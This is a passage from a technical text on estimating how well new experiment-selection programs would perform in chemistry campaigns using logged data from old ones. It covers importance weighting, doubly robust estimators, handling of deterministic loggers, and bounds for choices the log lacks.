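| A, A | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.047 | 50% |
| A, B | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.69 | 70% |
| B, A | 0.16 | 0.35 | 2.19 | 70% |
| B, B | 0.04 | 0.35 | 8.75 | 70% |

The logger's value is 57.2 and the target's is 69.4. Weighting the logger's campaigns gives the correct 69.4 on average, but more than a third of the target's campaigns are of type B, B, which the logger produces only once in 25 campaigns.

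### How the variance grows with length

The weights average 1 whatever the length of the campaign, but their spread grows with the number of steps. Suppose a logger chooses between two options with equal probability at each of 20 steps, while the target chooses one of them with probability 0.6. The average squared weight is then 1.04 per step and $1.04^{20}\approx2.2$ for the campaign. If the target's probability is 0.7, the campaign value is about 19, and at 0.9 it is about 20,000. This value is roughly the number of logged campaigns needed to match the precision of one campaign run by the target itself. Weighting can therefore work over 20 steps if both selectors are random and similar.

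Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* that the variances of the individual steps multiply, so the variance of the product of the importance weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Selectors in laboratories are seldom that random. In the running example, with 100 conditions and 20 experiments, suppose the logging selector takes its top choice with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks uniformly from all 100 conditions. The top choice then has a propensity of 0.9 + 0.1/100 = 0.901, and every other condition has 0.001. The target selector is deterministic, as most programs based on expected improvement are. A logged campaign gets a positive weight only if it contains the target's choice at every step, and its weight is then one divided by the probability of such a match. Everything depends on how often the target's choice differs from the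 logger's top choice:

| Steps where the two differ | Probability that a logged campaign matches the target | Weight of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 in 100 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 7,200 |
| 2 | 1.5 in 10 million | 6.5 million |
| 3 | 1.7 in 10 billion | 5.9 billion |

Two selectors that differ on only two of 20 experiments are about as similar as an evaluator could hope for. The probability of a match is then $0.901^{18}\times0.001^2$, so a laboratory would have to log about 6.5 million campaigns to expect one.

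Suppose the log holds 20 campaigns. Almost certainly none of them matches, and the estimate is zero. The usual standard error is also zero, because all 20 weighted results are identical. Taken at face value, the target's value would be exactly 0 per cent yield with no uncertainty. If one campaign did match, with a best yield of 93 per cent, the estimate would be about 30 million per cent. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare enormous values balance the zeros on average.

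Changing the logger's exploration rate would not improve this comparison. When the selectors differ at two steps out of 20, a match is most likely if the logger departs from its top choice about one time in ten, which it already does. More exploration would make the two differing choices more likely but the 18 shared ones less likely. If the logger explores less as it learns, its shrinking propensities can also invalidate the usual confidence intervals (see the section on new campaigns).

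### A logger that never randomizes

Now suppose the logging selector is also deterministic, and the two selectors choose differently at one step regardless of the results. The target gives the logged choice at that step probability zero, so the product is zero for every campaign, however many the laboratory has run. The ordinary estimate is then zero, and an estimate that divides by the sum of the weights is undefined, because it is 0/0.

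Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the overlap condition typically rules out deterministic loggers. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies*, derive the resulting bias for ranked lists such as search results. Translated to campaigns, it is

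$$E[\hat V]-V(\pi_1)=-\sum_{D_T:\;p_{\pi_0}(D_T)=0}p_{\pi_1}(D_T)\,U(D_T).$$

As with condition C in the single-choice example, the estimate assigns zero value to anything the logger could not have produced, so it is too low for a target judged by yield.

With noisy measurements, two deterministic selectors may agree after some results and differ after others. Logged campaigns in which they agree throughout then have a weight of 1, and the rest have 0. Averaging only the campaigns with weight 1 can bias the estimate, because which campaigns those are depends on the noise. If the selectors differ only after a disappointing early result, the average leaves out the target selector's unlucky campaigns.

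### Clipping and self-normalization

The simplest remedy for large weights is to cap them at some limit $M$:

$$\hat V_{\text{clip}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(w_i,M)\,U_i.$$

Clipping prevents one campaign from producing an estimate of 30 million per cent, but it biases the estimate towards zero, and the bias grows with the amount of weight removed. In the running example with two differences, a limit of 1,000 reduces the average estimate to about 0.015 per cent of the true value. Clipping makes sense when a few weights are somewhat too large, but here nearly all of the target's value comes from the large weights.

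Self-normalization divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of campaigns:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iU_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The result is a weighted average of observed utilities, so it can't fall outside their range. Jiang and Li note that this estimator is biased but consistent, meaning it approaches the right answer as the log grows. In a small log, the bias is towards the logging policy's value. With a single campaign, the weight cancels and the estimate is that campaign's utility, whatever the target selector is. Thomas and Brunskill point out that their self-normalized estimator likewise estimates the logging policy's value from a single logged run, and shifts towards the target's value as runs accumulate.

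The log in the running example holds one campaign. If that campaign's weight is positive, the self-normalized estimate for any new selector is the campaign's best yield, which is also the estimate for the old selector. This is more dangerous than an estimate of 30 million per cent because it looks plausible.

### Weighting each improvement separately

A choice made at step 15 can't change what the campaign had achieved by step 7. If the utility is a sum of rewards $r_t$ from the individual steps, the evaluator can therefore weight each reward by the choices up to that step and ignore the later ones:

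$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w^{(i)}_{1:t}\,r^{(i)}_t,\qquad w_{1:t}=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\rho_s.$$

This is per-decision weighting. It is also right on average, since the omitted ratios average 1. The best yield can be written as a sum of rewards if $r_1$ is the first yield and each later $r_t$ is the amount by which experiment $t$ raised the best yield so far. Most of these rewards are zero.

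Suppose the target differs from the logger's top choice at steps 8 and 15. Through step 7, almost half of the logged campaigns match the target, and each match has a weight of about 2. The weight of a match jumps to about 2,100 at step 8 and to about 3.9 million at step 15. The evaluator can estimate the improvement during the first seven experiments quite well from a few dozen campaigns, but the two selectors behave almost identically in those steps. Whatever makes one selector better happens from step 8 on, where the log contains practically no matches.

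Jiang and Li report that the variance of the per-decision estimate also easily grows exponentially with campaign length. They say that its self-normalized form, which divides each $w_{1:t}$ by its average over all campaigns, is generally considered the most practical of the pure weighting estimators. For a deterministic target, that average becomes zero once no logged campaign still matches the target's choices, and the later terms are undefined.

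### Doubly robust estimation

An outcome model can reduce the variance further. The evaluator uses it to predict the result of each choice and uses the weights only to correct the prediction errors. A later section explains how to fit such a model.

In the example with a single choice, the logger picked A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and the target would pick A with 0.3 and B with 0.7. Suppose a model predicts yields of 52 for A and 66 for B, when the true yields are 50 and 70. The model alone gives the target a value of 61.8, against a true value of 64. The doubly robust estimate adds to this the average weighted error, which is 0.375 × (50 − 52) for a record of A and 3.5 × (70 − 66) for a record of B. If one, two or three of the ten laboratories drew B, the doubly robust estimates are 62.5, 64.0 and 65.5, whereas weighting alone gave 41, 64 and 87.

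For a campaign, Jiang and Li apply this correction at every step, working backwards from the end. Let $\hat Q(D_{t-1},x)$ be the model's prediction of the total reward still to come if the next experiment is $x$ and the target selector makes all later choices. Let $\hat v(D_{t-1})$ be the average of $\hat Q$ over the target's own choices at step $t$. Then

$$\hat V_t=\hat v(D_{t-1})+\rho_t\big(r_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(D_{t-1},x_t)\big),\qquad \hat V_{T+1}=0,$$

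and the estimate is the average of $\hat V_1$ over the logged campaigns. With the true propensities and overlap, it is right on average even if the model is poor, provided the model comes from separate data. If the model is good, the estimate tends to have a small error even when the propensities are wrong.

Without overlap, the formula falls back on the model's forecast. At the first step where a deterministic target would have chosen differently, $\rho_t=0$, so the bracket drops out, together with every later result in the campaign, leaving $\hat V_t=\hat v(D_{t-1})$. If both selectors are deterministic and first differ at step 8, the doubly robust estimate for a campaign is the best yield after seven experiments plus the model's forecast of the remaining improvement. If they differ at step 1, the estimate is the model's forecast for the entire campaign, and it is doubly robust in name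 only because no logged result remains to correct the model.

With the slightly random logger, corrections after step 8 are possible but almost never occur. A laboratory with 20 campaigns would in effect be reporting its outcome model's forecast, and should say so.

The tests in the original papers used far more data than this. Jiang and Li used 5,000 runs logged by a uniformly random logger on a simulated task in which a car has up to 100 steps to climb a hill. When the data were suitably divided between fitting and evaluation, the doubly robust estimate had a lower error than weighting in all four comparisons. Another test simulated requests to potential donors over 22 steps, about the length of a campaign here, with 12 actions and 3,754 logged runs. A variant of the doubly robust estimator did best throughout, helped by a nearly perfect model of how donors' circumstances changed.

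Thomas and Brunskill found no estimator that was most accurate in every case. Their self-normalized doubly robust estimator had the lowest error of the weighting methods they tried. It was also more accurate than the model alone in a task where the model could not represent the truth. Where the model quickly became accurate, the model alone did better, because in a random environment the weights amplify even small leftover errors. They therefore designed an estimator called MAGIC, which uses weights up to some step $j$ and the model afterwards. It averages over several values of $j$ to minimize the estimated error.

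Switching from weights to a model partway through suits campaigns, since the weights are usable until the selectors diverge. But MAGIC estimates the model's bias by comparing the model's prediction with a confidence interval from the weighting estimate, and Thomas and Brunskill deliberately let it underestimate that bias when there are few runs. This is reasonable for reducing error in general, but for a laboratory with a handful of campaigns, the result would be mostly the model's own prediction.

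Jiang and Li also prove that better estimators can't remove all of this variance. Their result covers tasks in which the state is the whole history and the reward comes at the end. Write $v(D_t)$ for the true expected utility if the target selector takes over after history $D_t$. Without further assumptions about the outcomes, every unbiased estimator from $n$ campaigns has a variance of at least

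$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\Big[w_{1:t}^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(v(D_t)\mid D_{t-1},x_t\big)\Big].$$

The squared campaign weight multiplies the variance inside the brackets, which measures how much one experiment's result can change the campaign's expected outcome. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect $\hat Q$ reaches this lower bound.

The bound does not apply to an evaluator who knows more about the outcomes than it assumes. It assumes that a condition's yield at step 3 of one campaign is unrelated to its yield at step 12 of another, but the average yield is normally the same at both steps. An outcome model can use this similarity, whereas campaign weights do not.

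### Weighting by state frequencies

Liu, Tang and colleagues avoid the long product in a different way. In many tasks the decision-maker moves between states and can reach the same state by many routes. The evaluator can then ask how often each selector is in a state $s$, without asking how it got there. With $d_\pi(s)$ for that frequency and $r(s,x)$ for the average reward of choosing $x$ in state $s$,

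$$V(\pi_1)=E_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{d_{\pi_1}(s)}{d_{\pi_0}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_1(x\mid s)}{\pi_0(x\mid s)}\;r(s,x)\right],$$

where $V$ is here the average reward per step of a process that runs indefinitely.

One example is a circle of states on which one policy mostly moves clockwise and the other mostly anticlockwise, each moving in its main direction with the same probability. Products of action-probability ratios soon become useless as the number of steps grows. But both policies spend equal time in every state, so the ratio of their state frequencies is 1 and only a single-step action ratio remains. In general, the evaluator has to estimate the frequency ratio from the log, and the logger must visit every state. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds an estimate of future value to this method, so that the result is accurate if either the frequency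 ratio or the value estimate is accurate.

Weighting by state frequencies helps little in a campaign, because the state is the whole history and there is only one way to arrive at a given ordered history. Jiang and Li show that in this case the ratio of state frequencies equals the product of the one-step ratios, which is the weight the method was meant to replace.

The exception is a selector that ignores the order of its results, as a program does if it refits a Gaussian process to all the data at each step. Testing A and then B leaves such a program in the same state as testing B and then A. If the selectors differ only in the order of two experiments, they can agree again from the next step on. When both ignore order and yields do not drift, the outcome probabilities again cancel, and the weight for a set of results is

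$$w=\frac{\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{t}\pi_1\big(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid D_{\sigma,t-1}\big)}{\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{t}\pi_0\big(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid D_{\sigma,t-1}\big)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over the possible orders and $D_{\sigma,t-1}$ holds the first $t-1$ results in that order. Twenty distinct experiments have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, so the evaluator would have to sample them.

Merging helps more when the selectors differ in the order of their experiments than when they differ in which experiments they run. In the two-step example, merging A, B with B, A replaces weights of 1.69 and 2.19 with a common weight of 1.94. The average squared weight falls only from 4.29 to 4.27, because the largest weight belongs to B, B, which has only one order. If the target selector would test a ligand the logger never tried, merging does nothing to help.

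An evaluator might instead shorten the state, for example to the best yield so far and the number of experiments left, but this would replace variance with a bias of unknown size. Many campaigns would then share a state, so the weights would vary much less. The estimate would be biased because the selectors don't choose on the basis of that summary, and two campaigns with a best yield of 70 can have quite different prospects.

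### Effective sample size as a warning

Before trusting any weighted estimate, the evaluator should check how many campaigns it really rests on. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if one campaign has all the weight. In the ten-laboratory example, eight weights of 0.375 and two of 3.5 give an effective sample size of 3.9. For campaigns, it helps to compute it at every step from $w_{1:t}$. With 20 logged campaigns and a first difference at step 8, about ten campaigns still match after step 7, and almost certainly none after step 8. The evaluator can see from the drop where the log stops being informative.

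A low effective sample size is a good reason for distrust, but a high one does not establish overlap, because the formula uses only the weights of choices that occur in the log. Tanaka and colleagues give a small example in which the logger always shows the same ranking and the target shows it with probability 0.1. Every record then has a weight of 0.1. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the size of the log, although 90 per cent of the target's choices are missing from it.

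The average weight can reveal this problem. It should be close to 1 in a large log, but here it is 0.1, the share of the target's choices that the log covers. Self-normalization hides this warning sign by rescaling the weights. In a small log, a low average may also mean that the target's choices are rare under the logging policy rather than impossible. Only the recorded probabilities of those choices can be used to tell the two cases apart.

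### A benchmark with deterministic targets

In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) tested how these estimators and warnings perform when the target is deterministic. The target scores a group of people and treats a fixed fraction of them, chosen by highest score, for example by sending them an offer. Each person gets one yes-or-no decision, so the weights are not products over many steps. Li used one synthetic dataset, one with real people and simulated outcomes, and three randomized trials, and generated the logs with random loggers. No propensity was below 0.02, so no weight could exceed 50.

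On the two datasets with known true values, the typical error was 5.7 per cent of the true value for ordinary weighting, 4.2 for self-normalized weighting, 3.0 for the doubly robust estimate and 2.9 for the outcome model alone. On the three trials, the methods were too close to rank, partly because the reference values were noisy.

Li then kept the targets fixed and changed the logger. The table gives the results for the least random version of each logger. A failure is a case in which ordinary weighting was typically off by more than 10 per cent.

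| Basis of the logger's choices | Median effective sample size, as a share of the log | Median largest weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own scores | 56% | 4.0 | 8.3% |
| Another model's scores | 42% | 16.2 | 13.3% |
| Scores unrelated to either | 19% | 50.0 | 31.7% |

Almost a third of the cases failed with the unrelated logger, although no weight was above 50, compared with 6.5 million for a match in the running example. Clipping gave no meaningful improvement in these tests because the damage came from many moderately large weights. When Li lowered the minimum propensity to 0.005, which allows weights up to 200, clipping reduced the median error from 11.1 to 9.0 per cent.

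Effective sample size helped to distinguish risky logging arrangements from safe ones. A randomly chosen failure had a lower value than a randomly chosen success about 85 per cent of the time. It was much less useful within one log, which is all that most laboratories have. For each of 450 logs, Li ranked 12 targets by effective sample size and compared the ranking with the actual errors. The median correlation was only −0.11, and the correlation had the right sign in 58 per cent of the logs. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that the new selector with the highest effective sample size has the most accurate estimate.

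Replacing the true propensities with estimates did more harm than any change of logger. The share of failures for ordinary weighting rose from 6.3 per cent to between 37 and 63 per cent, depending on the propensity model, while the doubly robust estimate hardly changed. With the crudest model, which gave everyone the same propensity, the largest errors occurred where the effective sample size looked best. For a deterministic target, effective sample size is the share of records that match the target multiplied by the evenness of their weights. A constant propensity makes those weights look perfectly even, however uneven the true ones are. An evaluator who has fitted propensities to a chemist's past choices faces the same danger.

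Li also measured the effect of tuning a target on the data used to evaluate it. On the two datasets with known values, the doubly robust estimate was too high by 6.9 and 23.6 per cent. Fitting the outcome model on separate data, a common precaution, made the bias worse when the target had been tuned on the evaluation data. Tuning the target on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58 to 92 per cent across eight settings, although this evaluates the tuning procedure rather than the final target. A laboratory that wants to tune a new selector on its old campaigns would need to set some aside first, which is hard when the log holds only one.

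## Estimators for logs with little or no randomness

Importance weighting fails when a deterministic logger and the target selector choose differently, so several estimators use another source of variation instead of random choices. Most come from online advertising and similar settings, where each record is one decision about one new visitor. The closest laboratory equivalent is a fixed rule that proposes conditions for one new substrate after another. These estimators suit a campaign much less well, because every choice in it depends on earlier results.

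### Pooling deterministic loggers

Suppose a laboratory's software always picked ligand A in January and, after an update, always picked ligand B in February. Neither version randomized, but if the laboratory tested ten substrates each month and their general mix stayed the same, the ligand a substrate got depended only on when it was tested. The evaluator can then treat the two versions as one random logger with propensities of 0.5.

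Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, proposed an estimator for such logs that uses counts instead of propensities. Write $c_i$ for the facts that a selector can see before choice $i$, such as the substrate's structure, and $N(x)$ for the number of times that choice $x$ appears in the log. For a target rule that picks $h(c)$, the estimate is

$$\hat V=\sum_i\frac{y_i\,\mathbf 1\{h(c_i)=x_i\}}{N(x_i)},$$

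where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the rule agrees with the logged choice and 0 otherwise. The logger may learn from past results, but its choice must not depend on $c_i$, and it must make every choice often.

The theorem needs many runs of each option to give a tight guarantee. With two ligands and 100 runs of each, it guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that the estimate is within 88 percentage points of the true average yield. With 10,000 runs of each, the guarantee is 11 points. Actual errors would usually be much smaller, but the guarantee is of little use to a laboratory.

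The condition on $c_i$ matters even more. For example, a logger might always use catalyst A on one of two equally common kinds of substrate and B on the other, while the target does the reverse. Langford and colleagues show that the same log can then arise whether all of the target's choices fail or all of them succeed. Counting how often each catalyst was used would not reveal the problem, because each appears in half the records.

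They nevertheless tried the approach on about 20 million records from Yahoo's advertising system, which did take the web page into account. They estimated that reordering the displayed ads by past click rate would bring 8.6 per cent more clicks. But they also estimated a gain of 1.6 per cent from reordering the ads at random. That is hard to believe if the existing order already favoured better ads, so some bias probably remained.

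Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, allow the loggers to use $c_i$, provided that the loggers don't learn from the evaluation data and the mix of cases stays the same over time. They estimate how frequently each choice occurred for cases like $c$ over the whole log and use this frequency, $\hat\pi(x\mid c)$, as the propensity:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i\,\mathbf 1\{h(c_i)=x_i\}}{\max\big(\hat\pi(x_i\mid c_i),\tau\big)}.$$

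Like clipping, the threshold $\tau$ makes the estimator undervalue rare choices. In a test on 19 million advertising records, one policy picked at random among previously shown ads. Its estimated click rate fell from 1.54 to 1.11 per cent when $\tau$ rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Trained policies scored higher than the random one at both settings, so the ranking was more stable than the estimated rates.

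The comparison between January and February fails if the laboratory updated its software because harder substrates had begun to arrive. The difference in yield would then reflect both the ligand and the substrates, as it does when a chemist saves a special catalyst for difficult cases. The problem is worse within a campaign, because a learning program takes the results so far as its input and also adapts to them. Strehl and colleagues conclude that no general estimator can handle a logger that does both.

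Pooling can still work with whole campaigns as the records. Langford and colleagues point out that if a system rotated through several policies without regard to the case at hand, the "choice" can be which policy to follow. Say a laboratory alternated between programs P and Q over 40 campaigns, with ten campaigns for each combination of program and reaction type:

| Reaction type | Average best yield with P | Average best yield with Q |
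|---|---|---|
| Couplings | 85% | 80% |
| Oxidations | 70% | 78% |

A new rule that uses P for couplings and Q for oxidations has an estimated value of 81.5 on an even mix of reactions, against 77.5 for P alone and 79 for Q alone. The evaluator can compute this estimate without propensities for individual experiments. But a new program that departs from both P and Q partway through has no matching campaigns, however many the laboratory has logged.

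### Kernel smoothing over continuous settings

A target that would run a reaction at exactly 80 degrees may find no run at that temperature in the log, even if the logger chose temperatures at random. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, note that methods based on exact matches would almost surely reject every record. They therefore give weight to near matches as well, by means of a kernel, a function $K$ that is largest for close settings:

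$$\hat V=\frac{1}{nb}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x_i-h(c_i)}{b}\right)\frac{y_i}{f_0(x_i\mid c_i)}.$$

Here $b$ is the bandwidth, which sets how close a match must be, and $f_0$ is the logger's probability density over the settings.

Suppose the logger drew temperatures evenly between 60 and 100 degrees and the target always uses 80. With the simplest kernel and a bandwidth of 5, runs between 75 and 85 degrees get a weight of 4 and all others get zero, so the estimate uses about a quarter of the log. If the yield is 90 per cent at 80 degrees and falls by 0.1 points times the square of the distance from 80 in degrees, the estimate is on average 0.8 points too low. A bandwidth of 10 uses about half the log but raises the bias to 3.3 points.

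Kallus and Zhou prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows, and they derive the best bandwidth. In their tests, the method did better than dividing the settings into bins. In *Data-Driven Policy Learning for Continuous Treatments*, Ai, Fang and Xie (2024) also cover unknown propensities. They estimate the propensities by machine learning, correct for the effect of that step, and select the bandwidth from the data.

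Smoothing removes the need for exact agreement, but the logged settings still have to vary in a way that is unrelated to hidden causes of the yield. If the program always ran the reaction at 80 degrees, the log has no runs near a target's choice of 95. Near matches also become rare quickly as choices accumulate. If a quarter of the runs are close enough in temperature, and likewise in concentration and in time, only one run in 64 is close in all three. Even if temperature is the only choice, only about one in a trillion campaigns of 20 experiments would be close throughout. For ligands or solvents, the analyst must also define what counts as close.

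### Comparing cases near a decision boundary

A deterministic rule can treat almost identical cases differently. Suppose a frozen program uses ligand A for substrates with a size score below 5 and ligand B for the rest. Substrates that score 4.9 and 5.1 are nearly alike, so the difference between their yields mostly reflects the ligand. Near the threshold, it is almost as if the program had assigned ligands at random.

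Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend this idea to many features and several choices. For each logged case, they simulate the logger on many slightly altered versions of the case and record how often it makes each choice. If two choices both occur, the case lies near a boundary between them (or the logger randomized there). A regression on such cases estimates $\hat\beta$, the advantage of B over A. With two choices, the value of the target is then

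$$\hat V(\pi_1)=\bar y+\hat\beta\,(s_1-s_0),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average logged yield and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of cases that get B under the target and the logger. If the logged average is 60, B is better by 8 points near the threshold, and the target would give B to an extra 30 per cent of substrates, the estimate is 62.4.

The formula assumes that B's advantage is the same for every substrate. Without that assumption, $\hat\beta$ applies only to substrates near the threshold, which is still enough to evaluate a target that moves the threshold slightly.

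In a simulation with 50,000 records from a deterministic program, the method's typical error was about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a linear outcome model. The simulation favoured the method, because the simulated advantages were constant and the linear model had the wrong form. The team also applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons to the 80 per cent of customers with the highest predicted response. The selected customers spent less on average than the others, by 17 per cent of mean spending. Near the cutoff, however, the team estimated that selection increased spending by 35 to 92 per cent of the mean, depending on the width of the neighbourhood. Even with 2,758 customers, the narrowest neighbourhood gave an estimate of 35 per cent with a standard error of 59 percentage points.

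Few laboratories have thousands of substrates near one threshold. In a campaign, the boundary lies where two candidates have nearly equal acquisition scores, so a little measurement noise determines which one the program runs. Twenty campaigns will seldom come near the same tie. The assumption of a constant advantage also fails, because testing a ligand a second time usually adds much less than testing it the first time.

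### Randomness in user clicks

A website that always shows the same ranked list still gets different clicks from different users. Tanaka and colleagues use this variation to evaluate new rankings. They weight the value of each clicked item by the probability that a user would click it under the target, divided by the same probability under the logger. In their example, the logger always lists three items in one order, and users click them with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Under a target that varies the order, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.39 and 0.48, so the weights are about 0.69, 0.78 and 2.4.

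The estimate is right on average if every item that users might click under the target had some chance of a click under the logger, and if an item's value after the click does not depend on what else was on the list. The evaluator must also estimate the click probabilities.

Yield measurements have no clear counterpart to the click. Noise changes the reading for the condition that the laboratory ran but provides no reading for any other condition. A 96-well plate is a little like a list, but the laboratory measures every well. If a chemist picks one experiment from a program's list, her pick resembles a click, but she is then part of the logging selector, and the evaluator must again estimate a human's propensities.

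### Borrowing from other domains

*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) fills the gaps in one log with data from other domains, such as hospitals that used other treatments. Its estimator, COPE, first groups similar domains. It treats the expected outcome as the sum of an effect shared by the group and an effect specific to each domain. It estimates the shared effect by importance weighting over the group's pooled data, and the domain-specific effect with an outcome model.

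Suppose a laboratory has never run condition C, but a neighbouring laboratory has. An outcome model predicts that C will yield 60 at the first laboratory and 65 at the second, where the measured average is 72. The model's prediction for the second laboratory is 7 points too low, so the evaluator raises the prediction for the first by 7, to 67. This is correct if the model errs by the same amount at both laboratories.

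COPE requires every choice that might be made in the target domain to have been tried in at least one domain in the group. Natsubori and colleagues report that it outperformed existing estimators on a recommendation dataset, particularly when the target domain had few records and many untried choices.

Their grouping of domains by average outcome would be risky in chemistry, because two reactions can both average 50 per cent yield and need opposite ligands. Other laboratories' data may also have the same gaps, since chemists everywhere favour the same popular reagents. Even with a good match, the borrowed data improve estimates of single yields but do not show which sequence of experiments a learning program would have run.

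### When the log lacks the target's choices

The methods so far look for hidden overlap. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study what happens when there is none for some choices. They measure the problem by the support divergence, the average probability that the target gives to choices the logger never makes:

$$\mathcal D(\pi_1\mid\pi_0)=E_c\Big[\sum_{x:\,\pi_0(x\mid c)=0}\pi_1(x\mid c)\Big].$$

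In the earlier example, where the target picked B half the time and the never-logged C the other half, the divergence is 0.5.

Ordinary weighting counts an unsupported choice as zero, which is too low when the score is a yield. But if a laboratory scores selectors by negative cost, zero is the best possible score, and the estimate is too high for any selector that makes unsupported choices. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with scores between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy has a divergence of 0.6 or more, an evaluator who picks the highest estimate may choose it even with unlimited data.

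They compare three remedies for learning a policy from such a log. One is to forbid the unsupported choices and rescale the remaining probabilities. Another is to predict the missing outcomes. The third, which they found particularly effective, is to consider only policies with a small support divergence.

Forbidding choices that the log doesn't support changes the selector being evaluated. The target that picks B and C equally often becomes one that always picks B, with a value of 70. If the logger is a deterministic program, each history has exactly one supported choice, so every target becomes the logging selector. Restricting the comparison to targets with low divergence avoids altering them, but it excludes most of the new programs a laboratory would want to evaluate.

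### Bounds in place of point estimates

When the log can't determine a value, the evaluator can report the range of values consistent with the log. For the target that picks B and C equally often, that range was 35 to 85.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow such ranges by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. Formally, the true response changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

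$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,d(x,x').$$

They apply this to the features of users, separately for each choice, but the inequality works equally well for distances between reaction conditions.

Suppose a tested condition yields 70, the yield changes by at most 50 points per unit of scaled distance, and an untested condition lies 0.2 away. The two yields can then differ by at most 50 × 0.2 = 10 points, so the untested condition's mean yield is between 60 and 80. If these are conditions B and C, the target's value lies between 65 and 75 instead of between 35 and 85.

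With several tested conditions $x_j$, the evaluator keeps the tightest limit on each side:

$$\max_j\big[f(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\big]\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\;\min_j\big[f(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\big].$$

If another tested condition yields 50 and lies 0.3 from the untested one, it limits the untested condition's yield to between 35 and 65. Combining the ranges from the two neighbours narrows this to between 60 and 65. Khan and colleagues prove that untested conditions never tighten each other's ranges, because the path from a tested condition to an untested one is never shorter through a second untested condition. The evaluator therefore needs only the distances to tested conditions.

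The weak point is the choice of $L$, because the log gives only a minimum. If yields of 50 and 70 occur at a distance of 0.4, then $L$ is at least 50, but the response may be steeper where nobody has measured it. Khan and colleagues advise against fixing one value in advance and suggest asking how large $L$ could be before the decision changes, and whether a value that large is plausible. They also warn that the ranges become wide when there are many features or when the features are categories. A change of ligand can stop a reaction altogether, and if $L$ is large enough to allow for this, the ranges may exclude almost nothing.

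Sometimes the chemist knows whether yield rises or falls with temperature, but not how steeply. If yields were 65 at 60 degrees and 75 at 80 degrees, and the chemist knows that yield rises with temperature over that range, then the yield at 70 degrees lies between 65 and 75 without any assumption about $L$.

In a test on online news recommendations, between 4 and 17 per cent of visits lacked overlap. With $L=1$, the ranges were 74 to 92 per cent narrower than those obtained by assuming only that a response lies between 0 and 1. A plain outcome model overestimated the target's value.

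These ranges do not include sampling error, which matters in a small log. In a second test, using yeast data, Khan and colleagues simulated many logs and counted how often the range came within 0.01 of covering the true value. With $L=4$, it did so in 98 per cent of logs with 10,000 records but only 68 per cent of logs with 1,000. Even without a smoothness assumption, the ranges did so in only 75 per cent of the 1,000-record logs. A laboratory with 20 noisy measurements would need to widen its ranges considerably.

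### How the bounds widen along a campaign

The discussion so far covers only single choices. In a campaign, an uncertain outcome also makes the next choice uncertain. Suppose the target's first untested condition has a yield between 60 and 80. The program may abandon that solvent if the yield is 60, test close variants if it is 80, and do something else if it is 70. The evaluator has to follow each possibility, and each may lead to another untested condition.

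With three possible outcome levels at each of five untested steps, there are $3^5=243$ histories. With 20 untested steps there are about 3.5 billion. For a deterministic target and measurements without noise, the lowest possible value follows from working backwards through this tree:

$$\underline V(D_t)=\min_{y\in R(D_t)}\underline V\big(D_t\cup\{(x_{t+1},y)\}\big),\qquad \underline V(D_T)=U(D_T).$$

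Here $x_{t+1}$ is the target's next choice, and $R(D_t)$ is the set of outcomes for that choice that are consistent with smoothness, the log, and the results assumed so far. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest possible value.

Even all 243 histories may miss the best or worst campaign. A program might change its next choice when a result passes 73, which lies between the levels of 70 and 80, and the best or worst campaign could follow from a result near that threshold. Finer levels reduce this risk but make the tree grow faster.

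The individual ranges also widen as the target moves away from the logged conditions. Suppose the target's next three choices lie 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the tested condition that yields 70, with no other tested condition nearby. Their possible yields are 60 to 80, 50 to 90 and 40 to 100. If the utility is the best yield and the target also runs the tested condition, the campaign's value cannot fall below 70. Its upper limit is 80 after the first untested experiment, 90 after the second and 100 after the third, by which point the possible outcomes range from no improvement to a perfect yield.

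### When bounds can rank two selectors

The comparison is clearest when one selector's lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. Suppose selector P runs a certain logged condition among its first five whatever the results, and that condition yields 85. Selector Q can use only one solvent, and given the log and $L$, no condition in that solvent can yield more than 80. P then reaches a higher best yield than Q in every possible history, so the evaluator doesn't need to build the tree.

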